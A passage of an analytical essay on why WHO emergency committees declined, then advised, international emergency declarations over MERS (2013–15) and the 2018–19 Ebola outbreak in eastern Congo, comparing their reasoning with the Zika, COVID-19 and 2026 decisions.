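By 17 July WHO and the affected states had prepared answers to the members' questions. The committee then decided unanimously that the conditions for an emergency "have not at present been met". WHO (2013) says that members used "a risk-assessment approach" but doesn't say which risk they thought was too low. Chan accepted their view and called the situation "serious and of great concern". The committee reached the same conclusion at its third and fourth meetings, in September and December.

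### The surge of 2014

The committee faced a harder decision at its fifth meeting, on 13 May 2014, when thirteen countries reported on their cases. Reported cases had more than quadrupled between March and April, to over 140 in a month, according to *What needs to be done to control the spread*, an article from May 2015. Many were in the Saudi city of Jeddah, and *MERS coronavirus*, a review of the disease, attributes more than 60% of the cases in that outbreak to spread between people in hospitals.

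Keiji Fukuda, then an assistant director-general of WHO, explained the discussion to reporters the next day. He said cases outside hospitals might have risen because the virus was seasonal in animals, because Saudi laboratories were testing more people, or because the virus had become better at spreading between people. He called the last possibility the "most troubling".

The committee had several kinds of evidence against a declaration. Investigators who traced patients' contacts found few further infections, and travellers who took the virus abroad had not started lasting outbreaks. Europe, for instance, had recorded twelve cases since 2012, nine in people who had come from the Middle East and three in their close contacts, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *MERS-CoV* (2014). Five viruses from recent patients also showed no major genetic changes. According to CIDRAP,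 Fukuda added that minor changes can sometimes alter how a virus spreads.

The members concluded that the situation had become more serious but was not an emergency. Fukuda said they saw no "convincing evidence of increased person-to-person transmissibility", which was "the major reason" for the decision (Healio, 2014). A month later the surge had receded, and the committee's sixth meeting again found no sustained spread between people.

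### The test of sustained transmission

From 2014 on, the committee repeatedly said, in nearly the same words, that the virus was causing clusters of cases but that there was "no evidence of sustained human-to-human transmission". It used the phrase in May 2014 and again at its eighth meeting in February 2015, according to Arab News' *MERS/CoV no longer public health emergency, says WHO*. In practice, the test for an emergency became whether MERS had begun to pass from person to person in the general population, outside hospitals, without dying out.

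The International Health Regulations contain no such test. A disease that travellers repeatedly carry abroad and that then kills hospital patients could arguably meet all three conditions in their definition of an emergency, even with R well below 1.

There is still a good argument for the committee's stricter test. If R is below 1 in the community, hospitals can stop an outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and the world as a whole is in little danger. Every country is at risk once R rises above 1, so it makes sense for a committee to watch for that change.

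The evidence on R was reassuring, though incomplete. Figures from WHO's regional office for the eastern Mediterranean divide the 662 Saudi cases of 2014 into 292 primary cases, which had no known human source, and 370 secondary cases, which had one. Since every secondary case came from another case, dividing 370 by 662 gives a rough estimate of R for that year, about 0.56. This assumes that the primary cases came from animals. If many of them came from people with mild, untested infections, R was probably higher.

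The test can also be met only after sustained transmission has begun, because investigators need to find several generations of cases that they cannot trace to camels or hospitals. A committee that waits for this evidence will declare an emergency after the change it fears has happened.

### South Korea, 2015

A 68-year-old man flew home to South Korea on 4 May 2015 after a trip to the Middle East. He felt well when he landed and fell ill a week later. *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015) found that he had visited four medical facilities and been in contact with 742 people before he reached an isolation ward on 20 May.

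Korean officials at first relied on the low reproduction number. On 21 May they told the public that MERS was deadly but not very contagious, and they isolated 64 people. A week later they confirmed an infection in a patient who had not shared a room with the first man. They then ruled out a third generation of cases, but one appeared on 2 June. A patient from the second generation had spent three days in the emergency room of the Samsung Medical Center, one of the country's leading hospitals, before doctors diagnosed him. According to Choi, the health minister apologised on 31 May for misjudging how easily the virus could spread.

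An average of 0.65 infections per patient describes MERS badly because most patients infect nobody and a few infect dozens. In Korea, about 83% of the infections came from five patients. Many infected travellers can enter a country without causing an outbreak, and then the next one can cause a large outbreak.

The outbreak ended in July with 38 deaths and 186 confirmed cases, including one in a man who had travelled to China. *Exploring the Determinants of Perceived Risk of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 16,752 people were quarantined, with a peak of 6,729 on 17 June. Nearly all the infections occurred in hospitals. Of those infected, 44% were patients, 38% relatives or visitors and 17% staff, according to *The Spatial Allocation of Hospitals With Negative Pressure Isolation Rooms in Korea*.

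That study also estimates the economic loss at half a percentage point of Korea's growth, or about $10 billion, which is more than $50 million for every confirmed case. Much of the loss presumably came from people changing their plans, since by mid-June tourists had cancelled about 100,000 visits and department store sales were down 16.5%. Hospitals and clinics lost about 1 trillion won, by one estimate that Choi reports, and the government budgeted 178 billion won to compensate them.

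All of this happened without the declaration of an international emergency. *What needs to be done to control the spread*, published in the month the Korean outbreak began, had argued that regular statements from the committee reinforced the message that travel restrictions were unnecessary, and so might limit economic damage. The statements may have discouraged some countries from restricting travel, but tourists and shoppers still stayed away, although a declaration might have frightened off even more.

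### The ninth and tenth meetings

The committee met about the Korean outbreak on 16 June, when the country had some 150 confirmed cases. In its statement (WHO, 2015), it called the outbreak a "wakeup call" but concluded that the conditions for an emergency had not been met. The spread had stayed in hospitals, and the viruses showed no significant genetic changes. *WHO suspected of lying about MERS mutation* (Jung, 2016) describes a later dispute over whether the virus had mutated.

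The committee also took into account that South Korea, "after a period of organization", was now tracing and quarantining contacts effectively. Lee (2016) attributes the decision to the findings of a joint mission of Korean and WHO experts, some of whom took part in the meeting. South Korea's effective response is a reason that fits the treaty quite well, because an outbreak that one government is already controlling has less need of a coordinated international response. The members' confidence was justified, since South Korea confirmed only about 36 more cases.

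The tenth meeting followed a large hospital outbreak in Riyadh, shortly before the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The members agreed again that there was no emergency, but the rest of their statement could almost be an argument for declaring one. They wrote that the outbreak in Korea had shown that MERS in a new setting had "great potential for widespread transmission and severe disruption", and that many pilgrims would return to countries with weak health systems. They added that their advice "has not been completely followed" and that countries were not always reporting people who tested positive without symptoms.

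Countries were withholding some of the data that could have revealed unseen spread, so "no evidence" of sustained transmission partly meant that nobody outside those countries could look for it properly. The committee could have treated the missing data as a reason for alarm, as the committee on Zika did with its own ignorance five months later. WHO was still testing for sustained transmission of MERS on 2 February 2016, the day after the Zika declaration. It advised against travel and trade restrictions over MERS that day because it had no evidence of sustained spread in the community, as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy records.

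### Did anyone act on the warnings?

The MERS committee issued what it called "technical advice" instead of temporary recommendations, but the content was much the same as an emergency committee would normally recommend. In July 2013 it asked for better surveillance, contact tracing, infection control and research, and for countries to report all their cases. In May 2014 it "strongly urged" states to take "immediate steps", including support for vulnerable countries in sub-Saharan Africa and advice for mass gatherings.

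South Korea received that warning and, four weeks later, relaxed its checks. On 11 June 2014 its disease agency stopped requiring travellers from the region to fill in a health questionnaire, and made it voluntary, so that staff could concentrate on Ebola. Choi gives the numbers of questionnaires that the agency collected:

| Travellers from | 2013 | January 2015 until the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
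| Saudi Arabia | 11,740 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 166,538 | 17 |
| Qatar | 61,113 | 6 |

This probably did not cause the outbreak. The first patient had no symptoms when he landed, so a questionnaire about his health would not have stopped him, though it might have prompted him or his doctors to think of MERS sooner. The agency did prepare for MERS in 2014 by setting up testing, publishing guidelines and training staff. But the state audit board later faulted the guidelines for being lax and sought to discipline 16 officials, according to Jung.

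When Korea moved its staff to Ebola in June 2014, neither Ebola nor MERS was an international emergency. WHO declared the Ebola emergency two months later. Legal status therefore can't explain why Korean officials saw Ebola as more urgent, and the move doesn't show that they would have listened to a formal declaration on MERS.

A declaration also wouldn't have created the duty to report cases, because countries already had that duty, though some were neglecting it. It could have added publicity, which might have embarrassed governments into reporting more, or reached the doctors who saw the first Korean patient. After the outbreak, Korea amended its quarantine law, and a WHO declaration is now one of the things that can justify tighter checks on travellers from places near an affected area.

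### Judging the refusals by the outcome

MERS never became a pandemic. By 3 August 2026 health authorities had reported 2,649 cases and 960 deaths since 2012, according to ECDC's *Geographical distribution of confirmed cases of MERS-CoV by reporting country* (2026). More than four in five cases were in Saudi Arabia, where the annual count fell from 662 in 2014 to 205 in 2019 and 17 in 2025. One reading of this record is that the committee correctly predicted every time that the virus would not sustain itself among people, and that declaring an emergency would have been a false alarm.

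A good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one expert believed in 2014 that MERS had a 2% chance of becoming a pandemic, and another believed it had a 20% chance. The first gave a 98% chance of no pandemic and the second gave 80%, so the absence of a pandemic shifts the odds towards the first expert by a factor of only 98/80, or about 1.2. Someone who had thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now think there is about a 55% chance that the first was right.

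The longer record makes a constant risk of 20% a year unlikely, because the chance of thirteen quiet years since the first meeting would then be only about 1 in 18. But a risk of 5% a year would give about even odds of thirteen quiet years, and 5% a year is a lot for a virus that kills a third of confirmed patients. The later years are also weaker evidence about the risk in 2014 than this calculation assumes, because with fewer infections the virus had fewer chances to adapt to people.

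On the other reading, the committee may have been lucky, and the Korean outbreak was partly a result of its refusal to advise a declaration. This reading also has a gap, because it assumes that a declaration would have changed what governments and hospitals did, and the Korean record doesn't show that. It is also unclear how long such an emergency could have lasted. Camels still carry the virus, and the remedies the committee kept asking for, such as better infection control in crowded emergency rooms, are permanent work.

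I think the first of the two readings is too strong a conclusion to draw from the outcome, though the committee's judgement about transmission was reasonable given what it knew.

### What evidence would separate the readings?

Antibody surveys could help show how large the hidden risk was. If blood samples from 2013 to 2015 showed many mild infections among people with no link to camels or hospitals, the virus was spreading in the community more than the committee could see, and advising against a declaration was riskier than it looked. If such infections were rare, the committee's estimate of the danger would look sound. Laboratory work on how many genetic changes the virus would need to spread easily between people would also help.

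The committee's public statements never give a probability of sustained spread, so nobody can check whether members thought it was 1% or 15%. If committees recorded such estimates at each meeting, researchers could compare them with what happened across many outbreaks, which is a much fairer test than the outcome of a single outbreak.

To know whether a declaration would have worked better than a warning, one would need to compare how the same countries responded to the MERS warning of May 2014 and to the Ebola declaration of that August. One could count, for instance, how many hospitals trained their staff or started asking feverish patients where they had travelled. Korea's experience in 2018 is suggestive but inconclusive. A man arrived from Kuwait with MERS that September, and none of his 21 close contacts caught it. The country was far better prepared by then, but most travellers with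 MERS never start an outbreak anyway, and some Korean experts thought luck had played a part.

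## Why was the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo turned down three times?

Doctors understood Ebola in 2018 far better than they had Zika or MERS. Scientists had studied the virus since 1976 and now had a vaccine. WHO put its efficacy at 97.5% on preliminary data, according to The Scientist's *Ebola Outbreak Not a Global Health Emergency, Declares WHO*. So the committee on the outbreak in eastern Congo had little doubt about what the disease was or how badly it could harm people, but was unsure whether it would spread across borders and whether declaring an emergency would help or hinder the people trying to stop it.

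The DRC's health ministry notified WHO on 1 August 2018 of Ebola in North Kivu. Armed groups were fighting in the province, which borders Uganda and Rwanda. Doctors soon found cases in neighbouring Ituri too. The committee met four times over the next year and advised declaring an emergency only at the last meeting. Tedros accepted its advice every time, though in May 2026 he declared an emergency over another Ebola outbreak in the region without waiting for a committee.

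### October 2018: no exported cases

When the committee first met, on 17 October, there had been 216 cases and 139 deaths, according to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018). About eight major security incidents had occurred around the city of Beni in eight weeks. Some people avoided health workers, and doctors were finding patients they could not link to any earlier case.

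The unexplained cases threatened health workers' strategy of ring vaccination, in which they vaccinate each patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They can't do this for a patient whose contacts they don't know.

WHO rated the risk of spread as very high in the DRC and the surrounding region but low worldwide. The committee warned that without a more intense response the situation was "likely to deteriorate significantly". It still advised against a declaration, and its statement doesn't explain why. In *No emergency declaration for Ebola, WHO says*, Ravelo (2018) reported the committee's point that "not a single case has been exported".

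By February some outside experts wanted the committee to meet again. Lawrence Gostin and other health and legal specialists argued in *The Lancet* that a declaration would bring political, financial and technical support, according to Medical Xpress' *Global research team calls on WHO to declare Ebola a public health* (2019).

### April 2019: "no added benefit"

The second meeting, on 12 April, took place in a record week for new cases. CIDRAP's *WHO experts* gives a total of 1,220 cases, with 18 new cases on 10 April and 20 the next day. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said part of the increase came from better access to communities, which let health workers find more patients. He also said the outbreak would have been much larger without the vaccine.

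Robert Steffen, the committee's chair, said the members were almost unanimous. Healio's *WHO says Ebola outbreak still not an international health emergency* (2019) reports that his main reason, as in October, was that the outbreak had not spread beyond the DRC. The Scientist reported that he was also "moderately optimistic" that responders could bring it under control within a foreseeable time.

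The statement from this meeting (WHO, 2019) gave another reason, that there was "no added benefit" to declaring an emergency at that stage. Yet in the same statement, the members urged neighbouring countries to vaccinate their health workers "because there is a very high risk of regional spread".

The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières said the outbreak was plainly not under control. CIDRAP reported that Ron Klain, who had coordinated the American response to Ebola in West Africa, found the failure to control it particularly worrying because responders now had a highly effective vaccine. In Newswise's *Global Health Security, Law Experts React to WHO Decision to Not Declare* (2019), Rebecca Katz, an expert on global health security, and the health lawyer Alexandra Phelan said they were disappointed by the decision. Steffen's optimism proved wrong, at least in the short run, as there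 were almost 900 more cases in the next nine weeks.

### June 2019: Ebola in Uganda

In June a family carrying the virus travelled from the DRC to Uganda, where a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died. When the committee met on 14 June, the outbreak had caused 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, according to WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019).

Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, read out a statement in which the members accepted that Ebola had now spread internationally, with cases in Uganda. They also called the outbreak "an extraordinary event" and agreed that there was a risk of further spread. The outbreak therefore met the first two of the treaty's three conditions, but the members held that it still did not meet all three, because formal temporary recommendations from WHO would not improve the response.

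When a reporter asked Aavitsland to explain the debate, he said a declaration has only two consequences. WHO may share information about the outbreak even if the affected country objects, and it may issue temporary recommendations. He said neither power was needed, because the DRC and Uganda were already sharing everything and governments were already following WHO's advice.

He weighed this against the danger that people would take a declaration to mean a global emergency. Airlines might then stop flying to the region and countries might close their borders, which could severely harm the Congolese economy. He concluded that there was "really nothing to be gained" and "potentially a lot to lose".

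Aavitsland was wrong to add that states "have to follow" temporary recommendations, which are not binding. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because states have even less reason to want a declaration if they can ignore the advice that comes with it.

Another reporter asked why the committee did not use a declaration to raise money. Aavitsland replied that this would be "a misuse of the instrument", and that the deaths in the DRC were reason enough for donors to pay. But he called the members' disappointment at the lack of funding "perhaps our most important point". WHO needed $98 million for February to July and had received $43.6 million, or 44%. It had cut back some of its work to prepare neighbouring countries, although that work had just proved useful in Uganda, where officials had rehearsed in April for such a case.

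Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the DRC's health minister, Oly Ilunga, welcomed the decision as a sign that his country's response was effective. Jeremy Farrar, the director of Wellcome, a British foundation that had funded research on Ebola vaccines, said the epidemic was in "a frightening phase".

### July 2019: a patient in Goma

A month later a man with Ebola boarded a bus from Beni to Goma, a city of about 2 million people on the border with Rwanda. He was not on any list of contacts. When the bus broke down he took a motorbike to a health centre, where staff confirmed the diagnosis within an hour. He later died. Health workers vaccinated 75 of his contacts, and when the committee met on 17 July nobody else in the city had fallen ill.

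Tedros called the Goma case a "game-changer". Goma was a worrying place for Ebola to turn up because it has an airport with international flights and 15,000 people cross from the city into Rwanda every day, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). The outbreak had reached 2,512 cases, with about 80 new ones a week.

This time the members advised a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day. Steffen gave four reasons for the change, according to Healio's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC a global public health emergency* (2019):

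- the virus might spread from Goma;
- transmission in Beni, which had seeded outbreaks elsewhere before, was intense again;
- the response had been going on for a year;
- attackers had killed two Ebola workers, which showed how dangerous the work still was.

The legal difference between June and July is hard to find in this list. Goma is inside the DRC, so the new case, unlike the June cases, was not international spread. WHO still rated the risk as very high in the country and region and low globally, as it had in October 2018. Steffen called the outbreak "still a regional emergency and by no way a global threat". Aavitsland had said nearly the same thing in June to explain why the committee was not advising a declaration.

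The recommendations hardly changed either. In June the members had advised better screening at borders, faster approval of experimental vaccines and treatments, mapping of population movements and closer work with communities, and in July all of these became formal temporary recommendations. The members had opposed travel restrictions throughout, but in July they used stronger language. They wrote that no country should close its borders, because travellers would then use informal crossings where nobody checks for disease.

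The members had changed their judgement on the third condition and now thought the outbreak required a coordinated international response under the Regulations. This change can be defended, because a committee can reasonably wait while it expects responders to contain an outbreak soon, and by July they had not done so in Beni. The virus could also leave the region more easily from Goma than from the villages and towns where it had been spreading. But the committee deliberates in private, and its members may instead have grown tired of defending an unpopular position.

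### Did the committee apply the treaty's test?

WHO's critics in this period included aid agencies, public health officials and especially international lawyers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The refusals are open to two legal objections based on the text of the Regulations.

In October and April, Steffen's main reason against a declaration was that no case had left the DRC. But the treaty requires only a risk of international spread, and WHO had rated the risk to the region as very high. A risk to neighbouring states such as Uganda and Rwanda is enough to meet that requirement. The committee's reasoning is difficult to defend. Like the MERS committee's test of sustained transmission, waiting for an exported case delays the declaration until after the event it should help to prevent.

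The other objection is to the committee's reasoning in June. The third condition is that an event may require a coordinated international response, but the committee asked whether formal recommendations would improve the response already under way. These questions can have different answers, because an outbreak may need a coordinated international response and already have one, at least in part. WHO, UN peacekeepers, two governments and several donors were working on this outbreak, and the members wanted the rest of the world to do more, which looks like a need for international coordination.

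The committee could reply that it is allowed to consider border closures because Articles 2 and 12 both mention interference with travel and trade. But those articles give weaker support for concluding that an outbreak doesn't meet the definition of an emergency. The Regulations give a committee no clear way to say that an event qualifies but that declaring an emergency would do harm. Members who believe both are likely to argue that some condition is unmet, as they did in June.

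### What counts as a gain?

Even if weighing benefits against harms is allowed, the June argument has a gap, because Aavitsland counted the two differently. For benefits, he considered only the legal effects of a declaration and set aside the money it might attract. For harms, he counted closed borders and cancelled flights, which are not legal effects either. WHO would have advised against them, as it always does, and they would have come from frightened governments and airlines reacting to the word "emergency". If the calculation includes those reactions, it seems it should also include how donors would react.

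Johan Giesecke, writing for a group of experts who advise WHO on infectious hazards, warned in a *Lancet* article that using a declaration to raise awareness and money "could jeopardize the future effectiveness" of the Regulations outside the health sector (excerpted in KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation*). Presumably he was thinking of trade and transport ministries, which may stop taking declarations seriously if they suspect that WHO issues them to raise funds. This is a real drawback, though it would come later and is hard to measure. The objection also applies mainly to outbreaks that don't otherwise qualify, and the critics thought this one did.

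Some evidence supported the fear of border closures. *Provoking Barriers*, a study of the 2014 Ebola emergency, found that close to 25% of states imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice in that outbreak and in the 2009 influenza pandemic. It argues that declarations may make this worse as long as states face no consequences for ignoring WHO. The 25% figure doesn't show how much worse, because WHO declared an emergency in both cases, and both diseases were frightening enough that some governments would surely have closed their borders anyway.

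By July a closed border would have done more damage than in June, because so many people in Goma depended on crossing into Rwanda. The committee had counted this danger against a declaration in June, but when it discussed the unintended consequences again in July, it decided that countries should anticipate and prevent them.

### The case for the refusals

Giesecke argued more broadly that a declaration would have added little in practice. The DRC and Uganda were sharing information promptly. Ten months into the outbreak, with many people crossing the border every day, the Ugandan cases were confined to one family. CFR notes that many people praised WHO's work on the ground even while critics attacked the refusals.

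The obstacles responders faced also make this defence plausible. Armed groups attacked health workers, whom many residents distrusted. The UN's Ebola coordinator told the July meeting that insecurity was the greatest concern. A declaration would not disarm militias or persuade families to send sick relatives to treatment centres. It might even deepen distrust if people in Beni who had lived with years of violence saw the world take notice only when a disease threatened to spread abroad.

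Lack of money was the other obstacle, and here the defence of not declaring is weaker, because a declaration could have attracted funds. Ordinary appeals had not raised enough. Tedros asked donors in April to close a gap of $104 million, and he was still asking in June. In July the committee's members complained that, despite their earlier advice, the world had not contributed adequate money or staff, and they listed this among their concerns just before concluding that the conditions for an emergency were met. They did not say that they were declaring an emergency to raise money, but the shortage had evidently become part of the case for a coordinated response.

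### Before and after the declaration

The table shows how the outbreak grew between the four meetings and in the three months after the declaration. The weekly averages are calculated from the totals.

| Date of count | Cases | Deaths | Average new cases per week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | – |
| 12 April 2019 | 1,220 | – | 39 |
| 14 June 2019 | 2,108 | 1,411 | 99 |
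| 17 July 2019 | 2,512 | 1,675 | 86 |
| 18 October 2019 | 3,114 | 2,123 | 45 |

The last row comes from UN News' *UN Committee says Ebola in DR Congo still an international public health*, which counts only confirmed cases. The earlier totals include probable cases, so the true average after the declaration was somewhat higher than 45. If there were 100 probable cases by October, it would be about 53. Medical Xpress' *Ebola still an 'urgent' global health emergency* (2019) gives a slightly higher death toll of 2,144.

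The DRC declared the outbreak over on 25 June 2020, after about 3,470 cases and nearly 2,300 deaths. It was the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history, after the one in West Africa.

The table shows that new cases fell by nearly half in the three months after the declaration, but the declaration may not have caused the fall, because the epidemic was already slowing. The weekly average had dropped a little between June and July, and on the day of the declaration WHO reported that cases were decreasing everywhere outside the main hotspot of Beni. Committees also tend to meet after bad news, and an outbreak that has just had very bad weeks will often improve regardless of what anyone does.

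Several other measures that might have slowed the virus were under way before 17 July. Health workers had begun using smaller vaccine doses so that the supply would reach more people. The manufacturer, Merck, had agreed to double its production. The UN had put a coordinator in charge of its Ebola work, and officials were costing a new response plan. Nobody can separate the effect of the declaration from the effects of these measures, because there is no comparable outbreak with the same measures but no declaration.

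The funding record is even less informative. Tedros said in June that more money had started to arrive in the previous week or two, so an increase after July would not necessarily have come from the declaration. In July he and Ryan expected the next phase to cost more than $230 million. Medical Xpress reported that Tedros was still deploring the lack of funding three months into the emergency. Donors may not have responded to the declaration, or they may have given more but still less than the new plan needed. Comparing monthly donations with what each plan required would help show which happened.

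More than 70% of the cases occurred before the declaration, but that doesn't show that an earlier declaration would have prevented them. To do that, it would have had to bring in money, staff or political pressure that changed what happened in places like Beni, where responders' worst problems were violence and mistrust.

This outbreak still counts as a missed alarm, because WHO declared an emergency only after more than 1,600 people had died. But nearly all of the harm was in the DRC. Uganda was the only other country with confirmed cases, and it contained them. From Europe, the committee's estimate of a low global risk looks correct in hindsight, but it had little to do with whether families in Beni faced an emergency.

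## Were these decisions made by the same rule?

The committees on Zika, MERS and Ebola in eastern Congo all used the treaty's three conditions for an emergency. The table compares what the members knew at the time and what seems to have decided each answer.

| Decision | Known | Not known | What settled the answer | Were the effects of declaring counted? | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zika, February 2016 | Clusters of birth defects had appeared where Zika had spread | Whether the virus was the cause, and how large the rise was | "Extraordinary": nobody knew the cause | Yes, in favour: the precautions were useful either way | Yes |
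| MERS, 2013–15 | A deadly virus was spreading in hospitals, and travellers had taken it abroad | How many mild cases there were, and whether the virus could keep spreading among people | Risk of spread: no sustained spread between people | Not in the reasons given | No |
| Ebola in eastern Congo, October 2018 and April 2019 | The disease, a vaccine that worked, and a very high risk to the region | Whether the virus would cross a border before responders contained it | Risk of spread: no case had left the country | In April, yes: "no added benefit" | No |
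| The same outbreak, June 2019 | The virus had reached Uganda | Whether a declaration would help or hinder the response | Coordinated response: formal advice would add nothing | Yes, against | No |
| The same outbreak, July 2019 | A patient had reached Goma | Whether the virus would spread from there | Coordinated response: a year of work had not contained the outbreak | Discussed, but not decisive | Yes |

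The deciding factor differed between diseases, and in Congo it changed during a single outbreak. The committees may have used different rules, or they may have applied one rule to different facts.

### What the committees' statements show

Mullen, Potter and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020). They collected the official statements from all 66 committee meetings between 2009 and January 2020, on nine events, and checked each statement for the three conditions. They also noted other factors members cited, such as gaps in knowledge or a coming mass gathering. They left out press conferences because what a chair explains there depends on what reporters ask.

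They found that committees often did not specify which of the three conditions for a declaration an event met. The statement from the first Zika meeting mentioned none of them. In 2016 the yellow fever committee accepted that the disease was a risk to other states and that the response needed more international support, but still advised against a declaration. Committees considered the 2009 influenza and Zika extraordinary partly because the viruses were poorly understood. The MERS committee never called its outbreaks extraordinary, although that virus was new and much about it was unknown.

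Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the comparison to 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher labelled the themes in every statement, without starting from the three conditions, and the whole team then agreed on the main ones. They found the same inconsistency, but also a change since COVID-19. Statements averaged 1,020 words before that pandemic and 2,992 after it began. In 2022 the mpox committee became the first to go through all three conditions in its statement and report how its members disagreed. It did not do this again when it advised ending that emergency in May 2023.

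Both studies depend on the researchers' judgement about what a short text implies. Their findings differ, for instance, on the first meeting about the 2009 influenza. Mullen and colleagues record that the committee considered the event extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention of this in the 217-word statement. This is probably because Mullen's team also counted conditions that a committee had only implied.

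Two accounts of the Zika decision have a similar problem, because they rely on later statements. Mullen's team took the word "extraordinary" from the committee's statement of November 2016, when it ended the emergency. Hemmat's team explained the February declaration by "considerable gaps in knowledge", but cited the September meeting, which continued the emergency. Reasons for continuing or ending an emergency are weak evidence of why it began. The article that the committee's members published soon after the declaration is better evidence. It gives much fuller reasons than their first statement did, so a brief statement doesn't prove that the committee's reasoning was thin.

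### Do committees declare because knowledge is missing?

The members of the Zika committee explained their decision this way. The 2009 influenza declaration also fits this explanation, since the influenza committee advised it while asking for more information about the virus.

MERS does not fit, because its committee also lacked basic facts and kept asking for studies to supply them, but advised against a declaration. Hemmat and colleagues listed "more information needed" as a theme for influenza and polio, which became emergencies, and for MERS, which did not. On 22 January 2020 the committee on COVID-19 even put off its answer by a day because it had too little data from China, according to Mullen and colleagues. In July 2019 a committee advised declaring an emergency over Ebola, although it is one of the better understood dangerous viruses.

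Adding that a declaration has to be able to produce the missing knowledge may not save the explanation, because it isn't clear that a declaration would have led to less new knowledge about MERS than about Zika. Scientists in many countries could study Zika, while most of the data on MERS belonged to a few governments that already had a duty to share it and sometimes didn't. But publicity might have pushed those governments to share more.

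A narrower rule fits better. Committees may treat not knowing the cause of a visible harm as a reason to act, and not knowing whether a harm will happen as a reason to wait. In Brazil, babies had already been born with brain damage, and nobody knew why. With MERS, the harm that would have justified a global alarm had not happened, and the committee members did not know whether it ever would. The rule describes Zika and MERS well, but two cases are very few to base it on.

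### Do they wait for spread that has already happened?

The Regulations require a risk of international spread, but Mullen and colleagues found that some committees seemed to require that the disease had already spread internationally. They argue that this requirement would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to limit such spread. The pattern is clear in the refusals to declare an emergency over MERS and in the first two refusals over Ebola in Congo. The COVID-19 declaration also fits, because the committee's statement that day cited a significant number of additional cases in other countries.

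However, the MERS committee was waiting for evidence of sustained transmission between people, while the Congo committee was waiting for a case outside the country. Each outbreak would have passed the other committee's test. Travellers had carried MERS to Europe well before the refusal of May 2014, and Ebola was already spreading from person to person in North Kivu in October 2018. If both committees had used the same test, at least one would have declared an emergency.

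Waiting for spread also fails to explain the last two decisions on Congo. In June the virus had reached Uganda and the committee still refused to declare an emergency. According to Medical Brief, it justified this partly by observing that the Ugandan cluster was "not unexpected". Whether an event is unusual or unexpected is a criterion in the flow chart that states use for reporting, but it is an odd reason to refuse a declaration. A committee that reasons this way can refuse before a virus crosses the border because it hasn't spread yet, and still refuse afterwards because the spread was expected. In July the committee advised a declaration after a case inside the DRC.

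More recent evidence gives a little support to the MERS committee's version of the test. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 with a cluster of hantavirus, a severe infection that people usually catch from rodents, on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*. The early death rates were similar, with 80 deaths among 246 suspected Ebola cases (33%) and three among 11 hantavirus cases (27%). The hantavirus cluster involved passengers of several nationalities, and the virus had probably spread between people on board. WHO declared an emergency only over Ebola. Craig and colleagues think this was mainly because hantavirus has never shown sustained or rapid spread between people. The MERS committee repeatedly said something similar about MERS.

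### Do they weigh the consequences of declaring?

The Congo committee openly weighed the consequences of declaring an emergency in April and June 2019, although the definition of an emergency doesn't mention them. Consequences were considered in several other cases too. The Zika committee considered the wider benefits of mosquito control. Hemmat and colleagues point out that the COVID-19 committee, at its fourteenth meeting, wanted the emergency to continue partly to "maintain global attention", and that WHO, in its July 2019 announcement, called on the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts".

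This is the broadest of the four explanations, partly because it is so flexible. If a committee may count any benefit or harm and give it any weight, almost any decision looks reasonable afterwards. To be informative, the explanation must rule something out. It should at least predict that a committee becomes less willing to declare an emergency when the feared side effects get worse. They got worse from June to July 2019, because of Goma, yet the committee changed its answer from no to yes. For the explanation to hold, the expected benefits must have grown by more than the expected harms. That is possible, because the committee had lost confidence that the existing response would be enough, but its members never publicly compared the benefits with the harms.

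The 2026 comparison doesn't settle the question either. Craig and colleagues argue that declarations also reflect political risk, disruption to travel and fear of Ebola. These may well have influenced the decisions, but the Ebola outbreak was also far larger, in a conflict zone, and had no approved vaccine. One pair of outbreaks can't show whether politics made any difference beyond that of the medical facts.

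Mullen and colleagues argue that committees should not consider the consequences of a declaration at all. They hold that the Regulations give members no authority over political and social questions, that the committees lack the expertise for them anyway, and that WHO should deal with unjustified border closures separately. Article 12, however, requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic. To respect both points, the committee could advise only on whether an event meets the three conditions, and the Director-General could decide whether the consequences justify a declaration. In June 2019, the committee would then have told Tedros that the outbreak qualified, and he would have had to defend in his own name any decision not to declare an emergency.

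### Do they react to the last mistake?

Critics accused WHO of overreacting to influenza in 2009 and then of acting months late on Ebola in West Africa. Every later decision could be read as a correction of the one before. Craig and colleagues believe that the West African epidemic gave institutions strong incentives to act early whenever Ebola appears. In *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*, Liu, who served on an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, described the 2026 outbreak as the West African one "in an accelerated form". She wrote that Tedros had seen the same warning signs and "didn't wait".

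The timing of the refusals doesn't fit this explanation well. In September 2015 everyone on the MERS committee knew about the late declaration in West Africa, and they still declined to advise an emergency declaration. Five months later the Zika committee, with the same recent failure in mind, advised one. If West Africa made institutions quick to act on Ebola in particular, the three refusals over Ebola in Congo are even harder to explain.

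The idea may apply better to Directors-General than to committees. WHO assembles a new committee for each event, so its members needn't feel responsible for what an earlier one did. The Director-General stays in office and takes the blame each time. Tedros accepted three refusals on Congo and a week's delay on COVID-19, and many people criticised him for both. In 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox without his committee's agreement, and in 2026 he declared one over Ebola before any committee had met. He may have learned to fear being late, or he may have judged these two outbreaks to be more urgent.

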